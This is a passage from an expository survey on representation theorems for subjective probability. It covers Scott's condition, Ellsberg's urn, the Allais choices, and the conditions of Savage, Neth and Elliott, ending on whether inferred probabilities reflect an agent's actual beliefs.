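A ranking that agrees with a probability function must meet Scott's condition, because otherwise adding up the probabilities would give a contradiction, as it did for Ann. Konek uses geometry to explain why a ranking that meets Scott's condition, non-negativity and non-triviality agrees with a probability function. Each comparison between X and Y becomes a bet that pays 1 if only X happens, loses 1 if only Y happens, and otherwise pays nothing. Each bet is a point in a space with one dimension for each state. The bets with X ≽ Y, together with all the bets made by scaling them up or down and adding them, form one region. The bets where the agent treats X as less likely than Y, together with their weighted averages, form another. If the ranking meets Scott's condition, the two regions don't overlap,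 and a theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat surface fits between them. The tilt of that surface gives each state a weight. Non-negativity ensures that no weight is negative, and non-triviality ensures that the weights can be scaled to add up to 1.

Scott's condition covers lists of any length, but for a fixed number of states only a limited number of lists matter. For rankings without ties, Slinko reports that if a ranking of events on *n* states fails the condition, it fails on some list with at most *n* + 1 different comparisons. Four different comparisons are always enough with five states, and five are enough with six states. Peter Fishburn conjectured that *n* − 1 are always enough, but Conder and Slinko found a counterexample on seven states, where every conflicting list contains at least seven different comparisons.

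Slinko suggests measuring an agent's rationality by the length of its shortest conflicting list, since a more rational agent goes wrong only on larger collections of bets. Ann's conflict takes four comparisons, so by this measure she does better than an agent that ranks three cups in a circle, whose conflict takes only three. The measure indicates how hard a fault is to find, but a fault that is hard to find need not be small. An agent comparing events on six states, where every failure shows up within five comparisons, may be open to a sure loss, but Ann is not.

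### Checking a finite list of comparisons

An observer usually has a list of comparisons and not a complete ranking. Since each comparison is a linear inequality in the probabilities of the states, the observer can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states and a margin *t*. The program is to make *t* as large as possible, subject to

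- *p*(X) − *p*(Y) ≥ *t* for each observed X ≻ Y,
- *p*(X) − *p*(Y) ≥ 0 for each observed X ≽ Y,
- all probabilities at least 0 and adding up to 1.

If the largest *t* is positive, the comparisons fit a probability function, and the program has found one. With only the first three rows of Ann's table, the largest *t* is 0.2. Probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 achieve it, since the two sides then differ by 0.2 in each row. With the fourth row included, adding the four constraints gives 0 ≥ 4*t*, so *t* cannot be positive.

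If *t* can't be positive, the search also produces a proof that no probability assignment fits. Linear programming theory guarantees that the observer can pick comparisons from the list so that no state occurs more often among the favoured events than among the events they were compared with. At least one of the comparisons must be strict, and the observer may need to use some more than once. In Ann's case, the observer picks each of her four choices once. The observer can then show her which comparisons conflict, but not which of them she should give up.

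*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) describes a related test for complete rankings. The test extends the agent's comparisons from single events to collections in which an event can appear several times, like bundles of tickets, and checks for cycles. Ann's ranking of single tickets is transitive, so it contains no cycle. But if her comparisons still hold when she adds the same tickets to both sides, she can trade the four tickets she turned down for the four she took, one at a time, and prefer her new bundle at every step. The final bundle pays the same as the first in every state.

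### Why the probabilities are usually not unique

A ranking on a finite set of states usually agrees with many probability functions. If an agent ranks the left cup above the middle cup, the middle above the right, and "middle or right" above "left", the probability of the left cup can be anything between ⅓ and ½. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, describe this geometrically. Each equation *p*(X) = *p*(Y) cuts the space of probability assignments in two, and a ranking without ties corresponds to one of the regions between the cuts. Here the region is a triangle with corners (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (½, ½, 0) and (½, ¼, ¼), and every point inside it agrees with the ranking. Ties can reduce the region to a single point. If the agent treats the three cups as equally likely, each must have probability ⅓.

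Savage made the probabilities unique by adding more events. The condition behind the counting method, which Neth calls "event richness", requires that the states can be divided into cells so unlikely that adding any one of them to the less likely of two events doesn't change their order. Together with de Finetti's conditions, this guarantees that for every *n* the states can be divided into *n* equally likely cells. Suppose two probability functions both agreed with the ranking, but one gave the left cup 0.40 and the other gave it 0.45. The agent must also compare the left cup with 27 of the 64 possible sequences of six tosses of a fair coin, which have a probability of about 0.42. The cup is less likely than the 27 sequences under one function and more likely under the other, so the two functions can't both agree with the agent's ranking. With enough tosses, a comparison like this distinguishes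 any two functions that give some event different probabilities.

Adding event richness to de Finetti's conditions also rules out rankings like the one Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found. If Ann ranked the five horses together with enough coin tosses, and her extended ranking met both event richness and de Finetti's conditions, some probability function would agree with the whole ranking, including the part about the horses. No function agrees with that part, so if her extended ranking satisfied event richness, it would have to violate one of de Finetti's conditions. The violation would appear in comparisons between horses and coins.

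These axioms require infinitely many states. If there were only finitely many, some event X would be the least likely of those the agent treats as more likely than the empty event. Event richness, with the empty event as Z, requires a division of the states into cells that are each less likely than X. Since no event ranks between X and the empty event, each cell would be as unlikely as the empty event. By additivity, the set of all states would be too, which contradicts non-triviality.

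It isn't obvious that a reasonable agent must rank infinitely many events. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, criticised standard theories of subjective probability for relying on structural axioms, which he argued are not axioms of pure rationality. He also criticised the exact measurements these theories yield, and proposed conditions for upper and lower probabilities. Neth notes that R. Duncan Luce and Fishburn described other structure conditions that give unique probabilities on finite sets, but that these are complicated and less intuitive than Savage's. Mackenzie explains that a 1964 result by C. Villegas replaces event richness with two conditions. One requires continuity, and the other forbids atoms, which are events with some plausibility that the agent can't split into smaller events that also have some. The regions of an archery target contain no atoms if the agent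 can always divide a region further, but the agent must then still rank infinitely many regions.

### Ellsberg's urn

Sometimes no probability function fits choices that look sensible. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and Ann chooses twice between tickets that pay the same prize.

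| Choice | Option | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | prize | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | black | nothing | prize | nothing |
| 2 | red or yellow | prize | nothing | prize |
| 2 | black or yellow | nothing | prize | prize |

Like many people, Ann prefers "red" in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times she takes the ticket whose chance of winning she knows, which is 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. If a probability function *p* fit her choices, the first would mean *p*(red) > *p*(black). The second would mean *p*(black) + *p*(yellow) > *p*(red) + *p*(yellow), so *p*(black) > *p*(red). No probability function fits both choices, whether or not it gives red a probability of ⅓. Ann's attitude to money can't explain the conflict, because the prizes are the same throughout. Her choices violate additivity directly, since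 adding yellow to both tickets reverses her preference.

On one reading, Ann has made a mistake. She acts as if black balls were scarce in the first choice and as if yellow ones were scarce in the second, though the urn is the same and a shortage of one colour means plenty of the other. Howard Raiffa gave an argument for this reading in 1961, in which a fair coin decides which of her two choices counts. If Ann keeps to her preferences, she holds "red" if the coin lands heads and "black or yellow" if it lands tails. If she reverses both choices, she holds "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. Whatever colour is drawn, each arrangement wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a 50% chance of the prize regardless of what is in the urn. Yet Ann prefers the bet she holds under the first arrangement both on heads and on tails.

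The other reading is that she is reasonably cautious. Her evidence about black balls doesn't support any single probability, so we can model her with a set of probability functions. They all give red ⅓, their values for black range from, say, ¼ to 5⁄12, and yellow gets the rest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such an agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. With a utility of 1 for the prize and 0 for no prize, the values are as follows.

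| Ticket | Lowest expected utility | Where the lowest value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| red | ⅓ ≈ 0.33 | everywhere in the set |
| black | ¼ = 0.25 | black ¼ |
| red or yellow | ⅓ + ¼ = 7⁄12 ≈ 0.58 | yellow ¼ |
| black or yellow | ⅔ ≈ 0.67 | everywhere in the set |

The worst-case rule leads to both of Ann's choices for any set of probability assignments in which red is always ⅓ and black is sometimes below ⅓ and sometimes above it. Ann can also use the rule to answer Raiffa. On their own, "black" and "red or yellow" are worth 0.25 and 7⁄12, which average about 0.42. Tossing the coin after the draw makes the combination worth 0.5, because a shortage of black balls lowers the chance of winning with one ticket and raises it with the other. Ann can therefore be indifferent between the two coin arrangements and still prefer "red" to "black" when she holds only one ticket. This reply requires accepting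 that a combination of two tickets can be worth more than their average, which expected utility theory denies.

Ann's choices alone don't show which of these readings is correct. They rule out a single probability function combined with a preference for betting on the more likely event, but they don't establish that her beliefs form a set. She may give black a probability of exactly ⅓ and dislike bets whose chances she doesn't know, as Chew and Sagi's proposal about boxes with unknown contents would suggest.

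### Missing comparisons

Thin evidence can also leave an agent with no comparison between two events. Konek has no opinion on whether copper passing £2 a pound in 2025 is more likely, less likely or equally likely compared with nickel passing £3. This violates completeness, so no single probability function agrees with his ranking.

A set of probability functions can represent the gap if X ≽ Y holds exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a probability as Y. In another of Konek's examples, a game-show contestant thinks that a car is more likely to be behind door *a* than door *b*, and more likely to be behind *b* than *c*. The probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) both fit these comparisons, but *a* is more likely than "*b* or *c*" under the first and less likely under the second, so a set containing both doesn't rank the two.

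Some rankings with gaps do not match any set of probability functions. Konek's contestant ranks *a* above *b* but has no view on any other question, including whether "*a* or *c*" is more likely than "*b* or *c*". Every function that puts *a* above *b* also puts "*a* or *c*" above "*b* or *c*", so the contestant has failed to draw a conclusion from an opinion already held. David Ríos Insua, and later Shiri Alon and Ehud Lehrer, found the general condition. Suppose that Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every *i*, and that the X's together with *k* copies of an event A contain each state as often as the Y's together with *k* copies of B. Then the agent must have B ≽ A. For the contestant, X is *a*, Y is *b*, A is "*b* or *c*", B is "*a* or *c*", and *k* is 1. Some set of probability functions matches the ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies this condition, non-triviality, non-negativity and the requirement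 that every event be at least as likely as itself.

As with Ellsberg's urn, one can see a gap as a fault or as a sensible response to the evidence. If rationality requires completeness, the contestant should make up their mind, and a forced choice will produce an answer anyway. Konek reports the opposite view, that unspecific evidence calls for unspecific opinions, and James Joyce argues that in many such situations an exact credence amounts to pretending to have information that one lacks. This second view seems more plausible for copper and nickel, where a forced answer would add a comparison to the record but no evidence to support it. It does not justify the other kind of gap, where the agent's own comparisons already settle the question.

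An observer may find it hard to distinguish missing comparisons from caution. The functions in the set for Ellsberg's urn disagree about which of "red" and "black" is more likely, and about which of "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" is. An agent that compares events only when all its functions agree ranks neither pair, so it might happen to pick "red" and then "black or yellow", as Ann did, and make the opposite picks another day. An agent that follows the worst-case rule takes "red" every time, even if the prize for black is a tenth better in utility, because black's worst-case value is then only 1.1 × 0.25 = 0.275, which is still below red's. Repeating the choice with a small bonus on black can therefore provide evidence of caution that a single pair of picks cannot.

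## What preferences must be like for a probability to exist

Rankings of events come from bets with two prizes, but most acts have more than two possible outcomes. A representation theorem usually starts from the agent's preferences among all available acts. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, gives the general form of such theorems. If an agent's preferences over some range of options meet certain conditions, then exactly one credence function and one utility function (apart from the choice of its zero and unit) represent the agent as following a given decision rule.

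The claim of "exactly one" depends on which kinds of function and rule the theorem allows. Ranking events by their probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by the squares of their probabilities, so a ranking of events can single out one function only if we require its values to add up as probabilities do. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a whole ranking of options. Borhani and Green (2016), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, contrast this with revealed-preference theory, which starts from what the agent does in each of a set of situations and looks for a probability and utility that fit, though the pair need not be unique.

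### Savage's six conditions

Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, states Savage's conditions for acts that have finitely many outcomes. In plain words, they are:

- Ordering: the agent's ranking of all acts is complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever event A fails to happen, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
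- Monotonicity: replacing an outcome with a better one on some event improves the act, unless the agent treats the event as practically impossible, in which case the change makes no difference.
- Independence from the stakes: whether the agent would rather bet on X or on Y does not depend on the prizes.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
- Small events: if the agent prefers *f* to *g*, then for any outcome *x* we can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that putting *x* on any one of them, in either act, does not reverse the preference.

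The last condition implies event richness and rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. If *x* is Ann's death, there must be some event so unlikely that she would still prefer *f* even if it meant dying in that event.

By Savage's theorem, an agent meets all six conditions if and only if it ranks acts by expected utility, for some non-constant utility function and some probability function under which events can be divided as finely as we like. If an event has probability 0.4, for example, then for every number between 0 and 0.4 some part of the event has that probability. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function once we choose its zero and unit.

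Savage assumed that the agent considers a huge collection of events, including ones that take infinitely many steps to describe. Kopylov thinks a reasonable agent might be unable or unwilling to do that. He proves that the same six conditions guarantee an expected utility representation even if the agent considers only events that it can form from others in finitely many steps, such as those that depend on a finite number of coin tosses.

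### Probability first, utility second

The proof begins by using bets, called test acts, to rank events. Independence from the stakes and non-degeneracy make this ranking consistent, ordering makes it complete and transitive, and monotonicity ensures that no event ranks below the empty one. De Finetti's additivity condition follows from the sure-thing principle. Suppose Ann would rather win $100 if horse 1 wins than if horse 2 wins. Both bets pay nothing if horse 3 wins, so her preference must stay the same if both pay $100 in that case instead. She then prefers the bet on "horse 1 or 3" to the bet on "horse 2 or 3", as additivity requires. If event richness also holds, counting equally likely cells gives each event a unique probability.

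Savage can now use the probabilities to measure utilities, which reverses Ramsey's order. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1. If Ann is indifferent between $56.25 for certain and a bet that pays $100 if an event with probability 0.75 occurs and $0 otherwise, then $56.25 has a utility of 0.75.

We still have to show that Ann ranks more complicated acts by a weighted average. Take an act that pays $100 with probability 0.2, $56.25 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.4. Savage first proves that Ann is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The sure-thing principle then lets us replace the $56.25 inside the act with a 75% chance of $100. Divide the states into five equally likely events. If Ann preferred the sure $56.25 to the 75% chance within one of these events, she would prefer it within each, and exchanging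 them one event at a time would lead her to prefer the sure $56.25 overall. But she is indifferent between the two overall. After the replacement, the act pays $100 with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The original act's expected utility is also 0.5.

### The Allais choices

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage said he knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

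But many people violate it in the choices Allais described. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and Ann chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

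Ann takes A, because she doesn't want to risk a certain million. She also takes D, because a 10% chance of five million seems better to her than an 11% chance of one million. If she maximised expected utility, with a utility of 0 for nothing, then preferring A to B would mean

*u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.89 × *u*($1m), so 0.11 × *u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m).

Preferring D to C would mean

0.10 × *u*($5m) > 0.11 × *u*($1m).

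No utility function satisfies both. In the table, A and B have the same outcome as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Under the sure-thing principle, those tickets shouldn't affect either choice, and without them the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

Kopylov calls this pattern typical, while Neth claims only that people sometimes show it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational, since a person may reasonably care about the spread of an act's outcomes as well as each outcome separately. Ellsberg's urn also leads people to violate the principle. Ellsberg wrote that some did so cheerfully and others "sadly but persistently". Savage was in the second group when Ellsberg last tested him.

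### Probabilities without expected utility

Ann used the stated chances to compare the Allais options, and would presumably rather bet on eleven tickets than on ten, so her choices don't suggest that anything is wrong with her probabilities. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, set out to separate an agent's beliefs from its attitude to risk. Their agent uses its probabilities to turn each act into a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and then ranks the lotteries, though not necessarily by expected utility. Economists call such an agent "probabilistically sophisticated".

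Machina and Schmeidler drop the sure-thing principle and strengthen the condition about stakes. If X and Y cannot both happen, the agent's preference for betting on X over betting on Y must not depend on the prizes, or on what the agent gets if neither happens. An agent that meets Savage's conditions also meets this one, because the sure-thing principle lets us change what the agent gets if neither happens without changing the preference, and Savage's condition about stakes lets us do the same with the prizes. When there are three or more outcomes, an agent can meet Machina and Schmeidler's condition without meeting all of Savage's.

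As Kopylov states their theorem, an agent meets the new condition and Savage's other four if and only if it has a unique probability function, as finely divisible as Savage's, and its ranking of lotteries is continuous and respects stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome *x*, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as *x*. If it is more likely to do so for some *x*, the dominance is strict, and the agent must strictly prefer the dominant lottery.

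Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, provides an example. Start with the utility of an act's worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, add the gain in utility multiplied by *r*(*q*), where *q* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², the agent gives less weight to gains that are uncertain. Let nothing have a utility of 0, a million 1 and five million 2. The four options are then worth

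- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

This agent prefers A to B and D to C, as Ann does, and it uses the correct probabilities throughout.

Such an agent must still rank every pair of acts and never choose a dominated lottery, so the theorem excludes Birnbaum and Navarrete's subjects who chose the dominated lottery. It also excludes Ann's choices from Ellsberg's urn, because her preference between red and black depends on what she gets if the ball is yellow.

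Machina (2005), in *‘Expected utility / subjective probability’ analysis without the sure-thing principle or probabilistic sophistication*, extended the basic tools of the classical theory to preferences that need not satisfy either assumption, provided those preferences vary smoothly with the events in an act. This is similar to treating a curve as straight over a short distance.

### Conditions on test acts alone

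Neth finds that conditions on test acts are enough for an agent to have probabilities. Throughout, the agent strictly prefers the prize *b* to *w*.

- Outcome Independence: if the agent weakly prefers betting on X to betting on Y for one pair of prizes, it does so for every such pair.
- Non-Degeneracy: at least one such pair of prizes exists.
- Restricted Ordering: for any one pair of prizes, the agent's ranking of the test acts with those prizes is complete and transitive.
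- Certain Prize: the agent likes *b* for certain at least as much as any test act with prizes *b* and *w*, and likes any such test act at least as much as *w* for certain.
- Alternative Prize: if Z cannot happen together with X or with Y, the agent prefers the bet on X to the bet on Y exactly when it prefers the bet on "X or Z" to the bet on "Y or Z".
- Event Richness: Savage's requirement of ever finer partitions, stated for test acts.

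Certain Prize and Alternative Prize replace the sure-thing principle used in Savage's proof. Neth's first theorem is that if an agent meets the first five conditions, its ranking of events is a qualitative probability. His second theorem is that if it meets all six, exactly one probability function agrees with that ranking.

Neth also states the converse of the first theorem, that an agent whose ranking of events is a qualitative probability must meet the five conditions. This isn't quite right for Outcome Independence. An agent violates that condition if its preference between bets on two events reverses when the prize changes, but under Savage's definition it counts as treating the events as equally likely, so its ranking can still be a qualitative probability. If we assume Outcome Independence, the other four conditions follow.

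The conditions cover few of an agent's preferences. With three cups and three outcomes there are 351 pairs of acts, and if the agent strictly ranks the outcomes, only 84 of these pairs consist of test acts with the same two prizes. With ten outcomes, it is 1,260 pairs out of 499,500. (Event Richness needs more states than this, but the counts give an idea of the proportions.)

None of the six conditions applies to the Allais choices. Option B has three outcomes, so it isn't a test act, and C and D are test acts with different prizes. The lotteries in Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment have three outcomes each, so an agent can choose the dominated one and still meet every condition. An agent can also meet the conditions while finding almost everything incomparable. It must be able to rank one pair of prizes, but it may have no preference between life as a doctor and life as a rock star, or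 between two complicated investment portfolios. Outside the test acts, its preferences don't have to be transitive.

Neth acknowledges that his conditions still exclude some agents:

- Someone who enjoys gambling may prefer a coin toss for $100 or nothing to $100 for certain, which violates Certain Prize. We could treat "$100 won by gambling" as a different outcome from "$100", but if we can always redescribe outcomes in this way, the conditions no longer rule anything out.
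- Ann's choices from Ellsberg's urn violate Alternative Prize.
- Someone may have opinions about life on Mars and about rain tomorrow but no opinion about which is more likely, which violates Restricted Ordering.
- A Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes violates Non-Degeneracy. In this example, which comes from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, the monk may well have probabilities, but no choice could reveal them.

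No probability function agrees with how the gambler, Ann and the person with no view about Mars and rain rank events when they bet. Weaker conditions of the same kind would not change this, so an observer would need a different way to measure their beliefs.

### Credences that need not be probabilities

In all three theorems, events are sets of states, so an agent cannot give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same set, or treat an event as more likely than another event that contains it. People do both when they fail to notice a logical connection. Elliott therefore wants a theorem for agents whose credences may be incoherent.

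Like Ramsey, Elliott uses gambles with two outcomes, finds propositions with a credence of one half by swapping prizes, and builds a utility scale from them. Credences then come from Ramsey's ratio. An important condition is that this ratio must be the same for every gamble on a proposition P, unless the agent is indifferent between the gamble's two outcomes. If the agent meets all of Elliott's conditions, it maximises expected utility among these gambles, and its credences are unique. They lie between 0 and 1, and the credences in P and not-P add up to 1. On Elliott's preferred reading of the theorem, the agent also gives equal credence to propositions it believes are equivalent. But the credences need not follow the other rules of probability.

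In one of his examples, the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The agent values a gamble on P at 0.75 and a gamble on "P or Q" at 0.25, so its credence is 0.75 in P and 0.25 in "P or Q", even though "P or Q" is true whenever P is. Elliott considers it an advantage that the theorem allows such credences, because ordinary people's degrees of belief are probably incoherent. Neth takes it to mean that the theorem doesn't show how to ascribe probabilities to partly irrational agents.

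Elliott requires more of the agent's preferences than Neth does. The agent must be able to compare all the outcomes and gambles the theorem covers, which Elliott himself finds implausible for many ordinary people. It must also be neutral about risk in these gambles. Suppose an agent squares probabilities, as in the example of Buchak's theory, and its probability for E is 0.3. Even if we know its utilities, a gamble that pays the better prize if E happens gives a ratio of 0.3² = 0.09, while one that pays it if E doesn't happen gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Because the two ratios differ, this agent fails Elliott's test. It passes Neth's, because squaring doesn't change which of two events is more likely.

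The rule that credences in P and not-P add up to 1 also constrains Ann's choices from Ellsberg's urn. If she prefers red to black, her credence in red is higher, so her credence in "not red" must be lower than her credence in "not black". She should then prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but she doesn't. Her choices could be consistent with the theorem only if she failed to see that "not red" means "black or yellow" or that "not black" means "red or yellow".

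| | Savage | Machina and Schmeidler | Neth | Elliott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences covered | all acts | all acts | test acts with the same two prizes | outcomes and a class of two-outcome gambles |
| Allais choices | excluded | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Dominated choices between three-outcome acts | excluded | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Incomparable outcomes | excluded | excluded | allowed | excluded within the range covered |
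| "P or Q" less likely than P | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| What the agent gets | probability and utility | probability | probability | credence and utility |

### Coherent in simple choices, disordered elsewhere

These results give one sense in which an agent can approximately fit probability theory. The agent is fully coherent within a limited class of choices, however disordered its other choices are. In Neth's result, that class consists of simple bets on any event.

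Kopylov limits the events instead. He applies Savage's conditions, or those of Machina and Schmeidler, only to acts that depend on "risky" events, roughly those to which the agent is willing to assign probabilities. One definition he uses, from Jiankang Zhang, counts an event as risky if the sure-thing principle holds for both it and its complement. Yellow is not risky for Ann in Ellsberg's urn, because changing the shared outcome on yellow reverses her preference between red and black. If she follows the worst-case rule, "red" and "black or yellow" are risky. If there are also enough coin tosses to satisfy the small-events condition, these two events can have probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔, although she has no probability for yellow. Kopylov's approach therefore covers Ann's choices from the urn, which Neth's conditions exclude.

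The risky events may include two events but not their intersection. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in four colours, and Ann knows only that 60 are black or green and that 60 are black or yellow. She can give each of these events a probability of 0.6. But the number of black balls could be anything from 20 to 60, so she may have no probability for "black", the intersection of the two events. Kopylov shows that probabilities can still be unique on such a collection.

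The value of coherence in simple choices depends on how the resulting probabilities can be used in complicated ones, for example to give advice. Decision theorists advise people to maximise expected utility, but Michael Resnik pointed out that anyone who meets the conditions of a standard representation theorem already prefers the options with higher expected utility. Someone who violates the conditions needs advice, but the theorem provides no probabilities to base it on. Neth's theorem avoids this problem, because an adviser can measure Ann's probabilities with simple bets and use them to advise her on complicated choices.

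In Neth's example, an urn contains red, yellow and black marbles, and Ann prefers a dollar on red to a dollar on black. She then has to choose between two options that both pay two dollars on yellow, but one also pays a dollar on red and the other a dollar on black. Suppose her probabilities are 0.4 for red, 0.3 for black and 0.3 for yellow. Both options give her a 30% chance of two dollars, but the option with red gives her a 70% chance of at least one dollar, compared with 60% for the other. The option with red strictly dominates, so she should take it. This advice is useful because Neth's conditions would allow her to prefer the other option or to have no preference.

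Probabilities alone don't settle every such choice. Option A in the Allais table gives a higher chance of at least one million (100% versus 99%), and option B gives a higher chance of five million (10% versus none), so neither dominates. An adviser would need to know Ann's utilities and decide whether to recommend expected utility or a rule like Buchak's. To measure her utilities, the adviser could ask her to compare sums of money with bets, but Neth's conditions don't guarantee that her answers would be consistent.

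An agent's probabilities may not predict her more complicated choices, even if she meets all six conditions. Suppose Bea makes the same choices as Ann among test acts, so she meets the conditions perfectly and has the same probabilities. But whenever an act has three or more possible outcomes, Bea goes by the largest prize and ignores how likely it is. Her probabilities then don't help anyone predict what she will do with her savings. Elliott recognises that his own theorem has a similar limit, since conditions on only a fragment of someone's preferences can explain and predict less about the rest. An observer has to watch Bea make complicated choices to find out whether she acts on her probabilities in them.

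This meaning of "approximately" also doesn't come in degrees. If Ann maximises expected utility except for one cycle among three test acts, she violates Restricted Ordering and the theorem no longer applies to her, though it still applies to Bea.

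## Whether the inferred probability is the agent's own belief

Suppose Ann's preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, and his theorem gives her a probability of 0.75 for rain. It takes a further step to conclude that she is 75% confident of rain. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls the principle behind this step Representation Accuracy. Applied to Ann, the inference runs as follows:

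1. Ann's preferences meet the conditions of a representation theorem.
2. By the theorem, exactly one coherent credence function and one utility function (apart from its zero and unit) represent her as maximising expected utility.
3. Representation Accuracy: if a unique pair of this kind represents an agent's preferences, the pair consists of the agent's actual credences and utilities.
4. So Ann has those credences.

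Philosophers also use the third premise to argue that ideally rational agents have coherent credences, on the grounds that such agents' preferences meet the conditions.

The theorem doesn't support the third premise. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences. The objection that no mind could work like that relies on a claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences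 must be connected, and Representation Accuracy is itself such a claim.

### The same choices from different probabilities

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only if we assume that each outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow. Ann lives in New York and her utility is proportional to dollars, while Ben lives in Tokyo and his is proportional to yen. A dollar is therefore worth the same to Ann at either exchange rate, but twice as much to Ben if it buys 200 yen as if it buys 100.

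| | Dollar buys 100 yen | Dollar buys 200 yen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann's utility for the sum | *u* | *u* |
| Ben's probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben's utility for the sum | 3*u*/4 | 3*u*/2 |
| Probability × utility, for either of them | *u*/2 | *u*/2 |

Every act that pays money has the same expected utility for both of them, so they make the same choices. In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by a positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number without changing any expected utility, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1. Ann's choices would fit a probability of 0.99 for the first state just as well.

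Ben satisfies all of Savage's conditions. He prefers more dollars to fewer in both states, and the conditions don't require the difference to matter equally in both. The theorem gives both Ann and Ben probabilities of ½ and ½ if the observer describes outcomes in dollars, and ⅔ and ⅓ if the observer uses yen. This example simplifies one that Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published in 1990 to show that the "unique" probability depends on which outcomes we treat as constant in value.

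Economists and statisticians have proposed several ways to find the right probabilities. Jacques Drèze's method uses the agent's influence over the states. He drops Anscombe and Aumann's assumption that the agent doesn't mind whether the roulette wheel spins before or after the horse race. A jockey might prefer it to spin before, because if he learns that winning would earn him nothing, he can avoid the effort of trying to win. Drèze uses preferences like this to separate probabilities from utilities. The method only works if the agent has enough influence over the states, so it wouldn't help with exchange rates.

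Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using hypothetical preferences as well as the agent's actual ones. The observer asks Ben how he would choose if each exchange rate had a 50% chance. Ben would value a ticket that pays $100 under the second rate twice as highly as one that pays $100 under the first, so $100 is worth twice as much to him under the second rate. In reality he is indifferent between the two tickets, so he must consider the first rate twice as likely. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar result using an imaginary device that selects both the state and the prize. Their result doesn't require any outcome to have the same value in every state.

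These methods work if Ben can say what he would do in the imagined situation and would want the same things there. But they need more than his choices among the acts actually available to him, and an observer could hardly ask a chimpanzee about imagined situations. Even with fuller descriptions of the outcomes, the observer would still have to know whether dollars or yen have a constant value for Ben, and couldn't learn that from his ordinary choices.

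### Belief functions that are not probabilities

Even if we fix the utilities, credences outside probability theory can fit the same preferences under a different decision rule. Lyle Zynda gave an example in 2000 with a belief function that runs from 1 to 10:

*b*(E) = 9 × *p*(E) + 1.

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a grape under the left, middle and right cups, the values of *b* are 5.5, 3.7 and 2.8. This function isn't additive, because "left or middle" gets 8.2, while the sum of 5.5 and 3.7 is 9.2. To value an act, the agent subtracts 1 from its belief in each state, multiplies the result by the utility of the act's outcome in that state, and adds up the products. If a whole grape has a utility of 1 and half a grape 0.4, searching left is worth 4.5 and taking the half grape is worth 3.6. Every act's value is nine times its expected utility, so the agent makes exactly the choices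 of an expected utility maximiser.

A natural reply is that *b* is just *p* on another scale, as Fahrenheit is Celsius on another scale. Both functions describe an agent whose confidence in "left or middle" exceeds its confidence in "left" by 1.5 times as much as its confidence in "left" exceeds its confidence in "middle". The reply works for Zynda's function, but Meacham and Weisberg give one for which it fails:

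*f*(E) = 1 / (1 − *p*(E)) − 2, with *f*(E) infinite if *p*(E) = 1.

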